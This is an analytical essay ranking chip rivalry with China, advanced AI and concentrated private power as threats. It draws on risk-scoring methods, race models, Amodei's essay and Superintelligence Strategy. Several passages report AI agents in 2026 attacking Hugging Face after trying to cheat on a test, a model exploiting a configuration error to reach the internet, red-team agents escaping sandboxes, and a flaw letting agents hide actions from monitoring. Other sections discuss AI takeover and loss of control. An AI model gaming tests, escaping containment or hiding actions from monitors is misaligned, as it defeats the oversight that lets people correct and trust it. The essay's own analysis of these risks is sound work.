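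Engineered pathogens ranked first by a wide margin. If somebody hijacked every self-driving car of one make, the manufacturer could withdraw the software and owners could stop using the cars. In a mass cyberattack, operators could disconnect their networks, and in an extreme case someone could probably shut down the internet. But scientists would have to develop a countermeasure to a new pathogen first, which can take months or years. Taylor thinks AI could also help diagnose new diseases quickly. He worries that most American towns have detectives to investigate burglaries but nobody who could identify and contain a new pathogen.

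The test covers only controllability, so a danger without a kill switch may still be unlikely. The beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial, for example, got no clear advantage from AI. People can also contain some diseases without a vaccine. Health workers stopped the SARS outbreak in 2003, after about 8,000 cases, mainly by finding and isolating patients. That didn't work for Covid-19, which people often passed on before they felt ill. So how well people could control an engineered pathogen depends on how it spreads.

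Taylor's ranking also conflicts with his view that people should stop pretending they can control an intelligence greater than their own and should prepare for its rise. If people can't control such an intelligence, loss of control has no kill switch either and belongs beside pathogens at the top. He may have left loss of control out because his host, Demetri Kofinas, had asked him to rank a list of mostly ways people could misuse AI.

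### Kill switches that nobody uses

The United States and China have several ways to halt their chip competition. Either government can lift an export restriction, and Beijing could call its ships home from a blockade. But a Chinese leader who called off a failing invasion might lose power, which makes stopping harder. In the CSIS war games, the pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the invasion was failing, and nobody can recall a nuclear missile after launch.

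An AI developer can shut down agents that run on its own servers. But OpenAI didn't notice the July attack on Hugging Face until six days after it had ended, too late to stop it by shutting the agents down. Open-weight models are even harder to stop. American lawmakers have drafted an AI Kill Switch Act, which appears in material published by Rep. Lieu's office, but no American law can delete copies that people abroad have already downloaded.

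A shutdown can also cost too much to use on a mere suspicion. An operator who wants to minimise expected losses should shut down only if

probability that the attack is real × harm avoided > cost of the shutdown

Suppose an attack on a payment network would do $20 billion of damage and a shutdown would cost $5 billion. If the operator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the alarm is real, a shutdown would avoid an expected loss of only $4 billion, so she waits. She would shut the network down once the chance rose above 25 per cent, but the attack could spread while she looked for more evidence. The more a society depends on a system, the more harm a shutdown does. A hospital that replaced its scheduling staff with AI can't easily turn the AI off during an emergency.

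When private power is concentrated, a company's kill switch may be the threat, as Ukraine found with Starlink. Even the US government might disrupt services its own agencies need if it acted against SpaceX. Taylor's test therefore has to include who controls the switch and whether they have a reason to use it for the public's benefit.

### Internal unrest and great-power war

Kofinas also asked whether small groups or a rival state such as China posed the greater long-term threat to Americans. Taylor answered that, war and nuclear conflict aside, the greater threat to stability in both countries comes from within. He expects people to use technology to organise and arm themselves against their governments, and governments to respond with force that some citizens will see as authoritarian. According to the episode's description, he also expects people who lose out from AI to attack data centres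 and undersea cables.

Taylor's condition removes most of what makes great-power conflict dangerous. He argues that internal conflict will be more likely than war, but that doesn't make it the greater danger. If a war is 50 times less likely than a wave of unrest but does 1,000 times as much damage, its expected harm is 20 times as great. Taylor may be right that internal conflict will keep police and security services busiest, but he hasn't shown that governments should worry less about war.

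His evidence has other explanations too. Freedom House, which tracks political freedom around the world, has recorded years of decline, and he thinks this is because governments are reasserting themselves against movements that challenge them. But Rau and Stokes found that elected leaders were more likely to erode democracy in unequal countries, and their explanation doesn't require those movements to have become more powerful.

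Taylor doubts that Washington and Beijing could reach a lasting agreement to control AI. He compares AI with encryption, which scrambles data so that outsiders can't read it. After a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, the FBI struggled to get into an attacker's iPhone, and politicians argued over whether to make companies give the government a way to read encrypted data. Taylor thinks such a law would have failed because people would have bought encrypted devices from other countries. The comparison is convincing for AI models that anyone can download, but much weaker for training the most capable models, which requires huge numbers of chips from a few suppliers and data centres that are difficult to hide.

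### Stopping a harm and repairing it

People can sometimes repair a harm that they couldn't stop. There may be no time to stop a missile that is about to hit a chip factory, but the owner can rebuild the factory over several years if the engineers survive and suppliers deliver new machines. By contrast, courts, soldiers or crowds may be able to stop a new dictatorship in its first days, but the population may be unable to remove it 20 years later.

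| Harm | Can people stop it once it has begun? | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Export restriction | Yes, if the government agrees | Mostly, though lost customers may not return |
| War over Taiwan | Only if the governments fighting it choose to stop | Factories and trade can recover; the dead can't |
| Engineered pandemic | Depends on how it spreads and how soon a countermeasure is ready | The disease may disappear; the deaths are permanent |
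| Cyberattack by AI agents | Usually, once someone notices | Mostly, though stolen data may remain in circulation |
| Loss of control over AI | No, by definition | Possibly never |
| Owner cuts off a vital service | Only if the owner agrees or a government can force him | The service can return; a lost battle may not be recoverable |
| Takeover of a state with AI | Perhaps in the first days | Possibly never |

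Past dictatorships are not good evidence that a regime can last forever. Foreign armies removed the Nazi government after 12 years, and the Soviet Communist Party lost power after about 70. But past dictatorships all relied on people, and *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and others, argues that a state run by AI might survive without meeting its citizens' basic needs.

Death is irreversible, but a society that suffers many deaths can still recover and govern itself better. If people permanently lose the ability to change their government, they may be unable to correct its later mistakes. Counting every permanent loss as equally irreversible would hide this difference.

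### Whether human rule could be worse than AI rule

If somebody took over the world, who ended up in charge might matter more than whether people had lost control of AI. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking that rule by AI would be less bad than rule by one person or a small group using AI. He calls the paper a rough research note and is not very confident in its conclusions.

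Davidson expects the average AI system to live up to human moral standards better than the average person, because evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, while developers mostly reward AI models for being honest and helpful. Developers can also monitor their models far more closely than a society can monitor its members.

The average person or AI system wouldn't seize power. A person who did would probably be unusually self-obsessed, and might be vengeful or sadistic. If an AI system did, its training would have failed in some way. Davidson thinks its developers might still have given it decent aims, even if they failed to make it accept limits on its power. He also expects a very capable AI to avoid disastrous mistakes that a human ruler might make, though a ruler who followed AI advice could avoid them too.

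Davidson himself raises the strong objection that AI systems' values are much harder to predict than people's. Suppose, as an invented example, that moral scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15 for people, and an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 35 for AI systems. If only those scoring below 30 would seize power, the people who did so would average 23 and the AI systems 13, so AI rulers would be worse than human ones even though AI systems are better on average.

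He replies that a cut-off like this is too simple, because the willingness to seize power depends more on respect for law and cooperation than on long-term aims. An AI system could have good aims and still take over to pursue them, but this assumes that developers can teach an AI good aims more reliably than they can teach it to accept human control.

Two of his other counter-arguments make human rule look less bad. Most people value things like friendship and love, and a ruler who was already secure and rich would have less reason to hurt anyone. Future AI models may also learn mostly from automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness. The July attack, which began as an attempt to cheat on a test, supports the second argument, so a model's politeness in conversation is weak evidence of how it would use power.

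Davidson mostly compares how a human ruler and an AI ruler would behave, so he doesn't settle which takeover would be harder to reverse. A dictator dies, and his heirs may fight each other, whereas an AI system could keep running indefinitely. But a dictator could remove much of this difference by ordering AI systems to enforce his wishes after his death. A human ruler would probably want some people to survive, and they might one day regain their freedom, but an AI ruler might have no such reason to keep people alive. Someone who cares most about reversibility therefore has more reason to fear AI rule, though human rule is the greater worry if deliberate cruelty matters more to them.

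### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit and his co-authors argue that people could lose control even if nobody tries to take it from them. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, money and cooperation. In the United States, about 60 per cent of economic output goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. If AI does most of the work, workers will receive less money and so have less influence over what companies produce.

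Governments that get their money from AI profits rather than taxes could depend less on their citizens, as some oil-rich states do, and so have less reason to listen to them. Competition makes this shift hard to resist, because a company or army that insists on human decisions may lose to one that lets AI make them faster.

Fixing one part of the problem can make another part worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food and housing, but they become dependent on a state that no longer needs their work. Switching off a malfunctioning AI system also wouldn't help if the harm comes from systems doing exactly what their operators asked.

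Economic growth could hide people's loss of influence. In the milder version they still live comfortably, but in the worse one they can't afford land, energy or even basic necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them. Kulveit and his co-authors want governments to track AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, and to measure how many major corporate decisions AI makes. They also suggest taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because a country that adopts them alone may fall behind, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

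In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include the pressures that push people aside but leave out the resistance this would cause. People organise, governments change direction, and countries adopt technology at different speeds. The expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, much as a rumour can bankrupt a healthy bank by leading enough customers to withdraw their money. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

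This objection is a good reason to doubt that people would drift into powerlessness without a fight, but it is less convincing as evidence that they would win. Kulveit and his co-authors consider resistance, but think companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. A strike works only while a company needs its workers, so people have to notice the problem and act before they lose that leverage. Resistance could also end in a civil conflict and a repressive government, which might be just as hard to reverse.

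### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The events of 2026 were an early test of how prepared AI companies are. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this type of training, a model learns from rewards. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

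OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for concern, the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. The company's policy had committed it to pausing development at that level. This is decent evidence that a rule written in advance can change what a company does. However, OpenAI itself wrote the rule, judged whether its model had reached the threshold and decided when to resume.

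OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences. Some of the agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used and resumed training on 1 October.

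The pause made OpenAI's systems safer, but outsiders couldn't confirm that they were safe enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found another flaw during an earlier pilot review. Agents could have used the flaw to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards on its products, but the two organisations hadn't verified the repairs.

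A company loses much less by pausing briefly than by pausing for a year. Anthropic had promised to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A company that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful competitor. Voluntary pauses are therefore least dependable when the danger is serious enough to require a long one.

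### The White House accord and the laws

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of checks: controls on the models, an internal team that tests those controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

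The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out. It also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could pass very different audits. Supporters can reply that the accord is a first step. The signatories accept that it may make sense to write the measures into law later, according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*.

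On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. They also promised to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have their board committees meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines will make it easier to see whether the companies keep their promises, but the accord doesn't let officials punish a company for missing one.

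The accord does little about concentrated private power. It covers hacking and chemical or biological threats, but not an owner who uses a working, obedient model for his own ends. A board committee would be a particularly weak check at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg could replace its members.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and order a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But withdrawing a model from the market wouldn't have stopped the July attack, which came from agents in an internal test.

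American state laws mostly require disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act makes large developers publish their safety plans and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, generally requires reports within 72 hours. Faster reporting could help the authorities warn other possible victims, but a company can't report an attack it hasn't noticed. Fines and lawsuits come after the harm, so they work much better for damage a company can pay for than for a pandemic or a lasting loss of control.

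### How the choice of criteria sets the order

Analysts who agree about every threat can still rank them differently if they choose different criteria. The scores below are invented, and 5 is the worst. The three threats are unrelated to those in the hazard-rate example. Each total adds likelihood, severity and one other criterion.

| Threat | Likelihood | Severity | Imminence | Irreversibility | Total with imminence | Total with irreversibility |
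|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | **12** | 9 |
| Y | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 11 | **13** |
| Z | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 11 |

Ranking the threats by imminence gives the order X, Y, Z. Ranking them by irreversibility gives Y, Z, X, so X falls from first to last although its scores have not changed. A minister preparing for next year might reasonably choose imminence, while someone who wants to protect future generations might choose irreversibility.

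The totals have a deeper problem because the scores are ordinal, meaning they show only an order. A severity of 4 is worse than 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, and the step from 4 to 5 may be much larger than the step from 1 to 2. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains that adding or multiplying such scores is therefore undefined. If analysts relabeled the worst level of severity as 7 instead of 5, the levels would stay in the same order, but Y's total with imminence would rise from 11 to 13, putting it ahead of X.

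Many organisations instead use a risk matrix, a grid that combines likelihood and severity bands into a rating such as "medium" or "high". *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share (for example, less than 10 per cent) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Very different risks can get the same rating. If the top severity band starts at 1,000 deaths, a disaster that kills 2,000 people gets the same severity score as human extinction.

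A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. Krisper retells an example from Cox and his colleagues about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both could get the highest frequency rating, but the second would get a higher severity rating and so a higher priority. Yet the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the second.

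Cox adds that a matrix can do worse than random guessing when more severe risks are less frequent. For example, a matrix might rate a risk "low" if its likelihood and harm are both below 50 on a scale of 100, and "medium" if one of them is above 50. A 40 per cent chance of 35 units of harm is then "low", with an expected harm of 14 units. A 10 per cent chance of 65 units is "medium", although its expected harm is only 6.5. This matters for the three threats because their worst outcomes, such as nuclear war or human extinction, are probably among the least likely.

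Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, accepts that risk matrices have many limitations but defends them as a quick way to get results in a workshop and present them. That is reasonable if people treat the ratings as a start to the discussion, but small differences between ratings still mean little. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (eight2late, 2009) cites an analysis by the measurement specialist Douglas Hubbard, which found that 75 per cent of answers on a five-point scale are 3 or 4. When most scores are that close, one person changing a 3 to a 4 can decide the ranking.

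Krisper recommends replacing scores with real quantities and ranges that show the uncertainty. Analysts can do this for the economic cost of a war over Taiwan, and more roughly for an AI catastrophe. They can't yet do it for a private takeover of a state, because nobody has published a usable probability. They can still compare that threat with the others one criterion at a time, which requires ranking them but not adding up scores.

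## Which threat drives the others

Each of the three threats can make the others worse, though the rankings so far treat them as separate. Rivalry over chips gives governments a reason to rush AI development, and capable AI makes a lead in chips more valuable. The people who own the most capable systems can lobby against rules that would make the rivalry or the AI less dangerous. If one threat drives the others, reducing it first would do the most good.

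### Risks and risk factors

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes existential risks from existential risk factors. An existential risk is a possible event that would destroy humanity's long-term prospects, such as a pandemic that killed everyone. A risk factor is a condition that makes such catastrophes more likely without being one itself. War between great powers is a standard example. Humanity would probably survive it, but the governments fighting it might build deadlier weapons, take more risks with AI and stop cooperating against epidemics.

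The size of a risk factor is the amount of risk that would disappear with it:

contribution of a factor = total risk now − total risk without the factor

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 6, and the chance of one caused by AI whose aims conflict with people's at about 1 in 10, according to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. He also guessed that about a tenth of the total risk, or nearly 2 percentage points, would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight each other. The AI estimate probably includes some of that risk, because a government at war might rush out a system it can't control.

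Chip competition is mostly a risk factor, though a war over Taiwan would be a disaster in its own right. Advanced AI is both a risk and a risk factor, since a system could cause a catastrophe by itself or help a government or owner cause one. Concentrated private power is a risk factor when an owner blocks safety rules, but an owner's takeover of a state would be a catastrophe for the people living there.

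### Counting the same catastrophe twice

Suppose, as an invented case, that the total risk of a catastrophe is 10 per cent. Without chip rivalry it would be 6 per cent, without advanced AI 3 per cent, and without concentrated private power 8 per cent. The reductions are 4, 7 and 2 points. They add up to 13, although there were only 10 points to remove, because some catastrophes need more than one cause. This breakdown produces those numbers:

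| Causes the catastrophe needs | Risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chip rivalry alone | 2 points | A war over Taiwan turns nuclear |
| Advanced AI alone | 4 points | A system escapes its developer's control |
| Private power alone | 1 point | An owner shuts off a network that many countries depend on |
| Chip rivalry and advanced AI | 2 points | A government rushes out an unsafe system to beat its rival |
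| Advanced AI and private power | 1 point | An owner takes over a state with AI |

Ending the rivalry would prevent both the nuclear war and the rushed system, which together account for 4 points. Removing AI would also prevent the rushed system, so that system's 2 points count towards both reductions. The points for the AI takeover are counted twice in the same way.

The benefit of removing one threat therefore depends on what has already happened to the others. Removing AI would cut the risk by 7 points today but by only 5 once the rivalry has ended. An analyst who needs shares that add up to 10 can split the risk of each joint catastrophe equally between its causes, which gives 3 points for rivalry, 5.5 for AI and 1.5 for private power. Game theorists call these shares Shapley values. They are useful for a chart but less useful for a decision, since a government that ended the rivalry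 today would remove 4 points of risk, not 3.

The reductions in risk from removing each threat separately can also add up to less than the total risk. If two companies are about to release equally dangerous systems, stopping only one may barely reduce the danger. Each company then seems harmless to an analyst who removes one at a time, even though together they account for all of the danger.

No government can simply abolish AI or end the rivalry, so partial reductions matter more than complete removal. A treaty that halved the effect of the rivalry would remove 2 points from the total. The best available safety rules would remove 1 point if they cut the effect of AI by a seventh. If both cost the same, the treaty should come first, although AI contributes more to the total.

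### The case for putting China first

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known version of this case in a long essay on 26 January 2026, a date given by Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*. In the essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he lists those who might use AI to seize power, in order of severity:

1. The Chinese Communist Party
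2. Democracies that are competitive in AI
3. Other non-democratic countries with large data centres
4. AI companies

The order depends on who has the best AI and the most political power as well as who is most repressive, so democracies come before autocracies that have data centres but don't develop leading models. Amodei ranks AI companies last because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would need to do would be illegal or at least very suspicious.

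Amodei's list ranks four possible misusers of the same technology, so it doesn't rank chip competition, advanced AI and private power against each other. He discusses the concentration of wealth separately. A reader could accept his order and still think loss of control is more dangerous than any of the four.

Amodei starts from the premise that powerful AI would make a government very hard to resist. He describes drone armies, surveillance of everyone's communications, propaganda tailored to each person, and AI advice on strategy. He argues that nuclear weapons might not deter such a government, because AI might help it find nuclear submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches. It might also take over other countries through surveillance and propaganda, without a clear moment at which a nuclear response would make sense. He admits that these ways around deterrence may not be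 feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

He next argues that a lead in AI could grow, because each generation of AI can help build the next, and that only comparable AI could defend against the leader's AI. He then argues that China is the country most likely to overtake the United States and that it already uses AI for surveillance, including to repress the Uyghurs.

A critic in Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that an authoritarian state can repress its own people without threatening other countries, so Americans should ask whether China is aggressive, not whether it is authoritarian. The critic thinks the United States has by far the worse record of aggression, citing the invasion of Vietnam, the wars after 11 September 2001 and the seizure of Venezuela's president.

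The critic has found a gap in the argument, since surveillance at home is weak evidence of plans for conquest abroad. But the critic doesn't discuss Taiwan, which Beijing has refused to rule out taking by force. A government's past restraint is also a poor guide to what it would do if nobody could resist it. This applies to Washington too, as Amodei partly concedes by ranking democracies second.

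Even if China never attacked anyone, its use of AI for repression would harm over a billion of its own people, and Amodei thinks they are the most likely victims. It is less clear that denying China chips would protect them. The Chinese state already runs its surveillance system on the chips it has, so a ban could at best prevent a more powerful version.

Amodei's last premise is that denying China chips would work in time. He calls chips and chipmaking tools the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI and wants the US to stop selling China chips, chipmaking tools and data centres. He argues that China is several years behind in making the best chips in quantity, and that powerful AI will very probably arrive within those years. Democracies could then use some of their lead to develop AI more carefully, so putting the threat from China first is supposed to reduce the danger from AI as well.

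The chip controls have slowed China's chipmaking, but the rest of the premise depends on powerful AI arriving before China catches up. The critic also points to the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive measures look to another like preparations for attack. If Beijing responds to a chip ban by taking more risks with AI, Washington may feel unable to use its lead for safety.

Amodei has an interest in the conclusion. A chip ban would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and The Decoder notes that critics accuse the company of stoking fears to limit competition and point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. As the head of an AI company, Amodei also has an interest in ranking AI companies last, though he calls this part awkward to write and says they deserve a lot of scrutiny. His interest is a good reason to check each premise against other evidence. Huawei's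 and Nvidia's published plans support what he writes about chips, but no comparable evidence shows what Beijing would do with a lead.

He has also changed his mind about how much restraint is possible. In January he thought slowing AI substantially was untenable because authoritarian countries would continue, but by September he was asking his own industry to slow down.

### The case for putting AI first

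On this view, advanced AI could turn two familiar problems, chip competition with China and concentrated private power, into catastrophes. Without it, a lead in chips would bring money and better weapons but probably not lasting dominance, and a billionaire who wanted to run a country would need thousands of people to obey him. Making AI safer, or developing it more slowly, would therefore also reduce the other two threats.

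*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) covers the premise about rivalry in the most detail. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They consider what happens if one government tries to build AI far beyond human ability before anyone else. Every country is in danger if that government loses control of the system, and it can dominate its rivals if it keeps control. A rival that fears both outcomes has a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

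They expect sabotage to escalate in steps:

- Spies read the developers' messages and copy information about the project.
- Hackers or insiders secretly corrupt the training data, damage the model or make chips fail more often.
- Hackers openly attack the cooling systems or power stations that keep a data centre running.
- Armed forces strike the data centre or its power supply.
- The governments threaten or attack targets that have nothing to do with AI.

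Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other. They think it already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers and could delay the most dangerous projects without a treaty. Building data centres underground wouldn't be an easy way to protect them, because it could take three to five times as long as normal construction, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in.

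The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect because a missile launch is visible within minutes, while a rival would have trouble telling whether a training run will produce a better chatbot or a decisive weapon. OpenAI took days to notice an attack by its own agents, so a foreign intelligence service could easily miss a breakthrough or wrongly conclude that one had occurred. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, possibly by AI systems that report only whether a project follows the rules, but nobody has shown that two hostile governments would trust such a system.

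An attacker can hide sabotage of an AI training run because these runs often go wrong anyway. But if the targeted government blames a software bug, it learns nothing about its rival's resolve and may try again. It could also mistake a real bug for sabotage and retaliate. Escalating towards open attack might deter a reckless project, but it could also start a war.

The analysis supports the claim that AI makes the rivalry more dangerous, because neither government would have much reason to bomb a data centre if nobody expected AI to bring dominance.

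Hendrycks and his co-authors also give a reason why AI could strengthen private owners. They describe capable AI agents as turning capital into labour, because whoever has enough chips can run the equivalent of a skilled workforce. They are concerned with states, but the same would be true of a company. Here too AI magnifies existing power, since only an owner who is already very rich could buy that many chips.

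The weakest premise is that people can make AI safer without first reducing the rivalry. Hendrycks and his co-authors themselves worry that officials in a race might accept a 10 per cent or higher chance of losing control rather than fall behind. Before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. A 10 per cent risk would be over 30,000 times as high. If competition leads officials to take such risks, the rivalry is driving the danger from AI.

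### When racing erodes safety

Competition doesn't always make products less safe. Airlines and car makers lose customers after accidents, so they have a reason to prevent them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) notes that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can also counter the pressure to take risks. Competition is more likely to make products less safe when speed strongly affects who wins and when outsiders bear much of the harm.

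The political scientists Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe modelled a race between two states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). Each state can deploy a risky technology now or wait until it understands the technology better. It can also choose a more capable version, which improves its chances of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both. The result depends on how far apart the states are in the race and on their enmity, meaning how much each would hate to see the other win.

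A simplified example with invented numbers shows how enmity matters. A government values winning at 100 points and a disaster at −1,000. If it works carefully, it has a 30 per cent chance of winning and causes no disaster. If it cuts corners, it has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster and, if it avoids one, a 50 per cent chance of winning.

| Cost of losing to the rival | Expected result of working carefully | Expected result of cutting corners |
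|---|---|---|
| 0 points | **30** | −2.5 |
| 300 points | −180 | **−145** |

The government works carefully if it doesn't mind losing, and cuts corners once the penalty for losing exceeds about 144 points. In the full model, enmity never reduces the risk of disaster, whereas most other conditions can raise or lower it. Stafford and colleagues add that the United Kingdom would be unlikely to take great risks to catch up with an American weapon, but Russia might.

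A hostile state that is fairly close behind can be especially dangerous, because cutting corners may be its only chance of winning. The shared risk can therefore fall when it draws level. A state so far behind that it can't win even by cutting corners has no reason to gamble. Stafford and his co-authors compare this with runners near the end of a race. Those far behind give up, and those level with the leader can win honestly, but a runner slightly behind may be tempted to cheat.

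*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found a similar pattern among human players. People who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and players also responded to what their opponents had just done. The players' general willingness to take risks didn't fully explain the results. The experiment is useful evidence about how people compete, but the players weren't governments and their choices couldn't cause a real disaster.

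Safety improvements can also increase risk. Suppose the penalty for losing is still 300 points, but cutting corners brings a 20 per cent chance of disaster. Cutting corners then has an expected result of −280, so the government works carefully and the risk is zero. If researchers lower that chance to 5 per cent, the government cuts corners, and the actual risk rises from zero to 5 per cent. In the model, further improvements always reduce the risk once a technology is safe enough.

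*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. Learning a rival's true position can make a race safer or more dangerous, because two states may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are nearly level and sacrifice safety to win. In the paper's model, openness is safer overall except when a small lead is highly decisive, as people who expect an intelligence explosion fear it will be.

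*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the danger of a disaster. The firms can keep racing indefinitely when the danger is low, but they don't race when it is high. Holding back is harder when they can't see each other's capabilities. Persuading both sides that the danger is high could therefore make them safer, provided each can see what the other is doing.

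These models make the effect of export controls harder to predict. Controls could push China so far behind that it has no reason to take risks to catch up, but they could also leave it close enough to take those risks and more hostile than before. The second outcome is quite plausible, because Chinese companies have kept access to many foreign chips. Ranking AI as the top risk therefore doesn't justify ignoring relations with China, since how carefully each government develops AI depends partly on how much it fears the other.

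### The case for putting private power first

Supporters of this view assume that only governments can contain the other two threats. Voluntary restraint is fragile because a company that pays for safety can lose business to one that doesn't. Amodei gives the example of his own company, Anthropic, which runs filters that block help with biological weapons. For some models, the filters account for close to 5 per cent of running costs. A competitor could save that money by leaving them out.

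The second premise is that the owners of AI can block the rules. They can donate to campaigns and warn that regulation would let China win. The physicist Max Tegmark, quoted in NonZero's *AI and the New McCarthyism*, thinks the easiest way for American companies to avoid regulation is to say "But China!" If he is right, the rivalry with China protects private power, which in turn keeps AI unregulated.

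Amodei's essay supports this premise, even though he ranks AI companies last. He writes that American policymakers have largely rejected both chip controls and modest AI rules because there is so much money to be made. Data centres also account for a substantial share of American economic growth, so the government and the companies share a financial interest.

Amodei expects private power to become more concentrated. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2 per cent of American output at its height, and the same share today would be about $600 billion. Elon Musk had already passed that when Amodei was writing, and Forbes' estimate in November 2026 put Musk's fortune at roughly 3 per cent of output. Amodei thinks successful AI could create fortunes of several trillion dollars. If workers also lose their economic importance, ordinary citizens will have less leverage to demand rules.

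But governments have shown that they can overrule AI companies quickly. In June 2026 the White House banned foreign use of Anthropic's latest models, even by the company's own employees who weren't American citizens, according to Jacobin's *The New Cold War Will Be Powered by AI* (2026). Anthropic, one of the world's leading AI developers, complied by withdrawing consumer access. Its sympathisers saw the ban as revenge for Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of its models, while others thought the company had invited the ban by calling for government action.

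Supporters of the private-power argument can reply that commanding one company is much easier than regulating an industry. A president can issue an order over a weekend, but a law needs a majority in Congress, whose members have to consider who will fund their next opponent. The accord that six companies signed in September 2026 was voluntary, which is consistent with this reply. If the ban on Anthropic's models was revenge, it also shows why strong government power over AI isn't automatically a safeguard.

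New York, California and the European Union all passed AI rules despite the industry's money, which is evidence against the claim that concentrated private power drives the other two threats. The companies also disagree. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and Anthropic wants those sales banned, so any decision in Washington will disappoint one powerful company.

The argument barely applies to China's side of the rivalry. The Chinese government can restrain its own companies without first defeating a lobby, and weakening American billionaires wouldn't change Beijing's plans for Taiwan or its use of AI. Private power is therefore best seen as an obstacle to American regulation. Removing it would allow better rules, but politicians who no longer feared the companies might still choose to race China.

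### Remedies that work against each other

A measure that reduces one threat can increase another. Sebastian Mallaby describes part of this problem in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*. He argues that American policymakers' goals of staying ahead of China, calming an anxious public and preserving innovation partly conflict.

Competing with China over AI can centralise power in the United States. One proposal is a national project, modelled on the Manhattan Project, that would gather the best researchers and chips in one place. It might give the government a lead, but it would also give a president control of the country's most powerful AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors add that China could see such a site by satellite and would probably not wait for the project to succeed.

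Amodei wants democracies to arm themselves with AI, but he worries that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests oversight by branches of government other than the executive. That would protect citizens better, but requiring more people to approve decisions slows them down, and a government that thinks it is losing a race will be tempted to remove the requirement.

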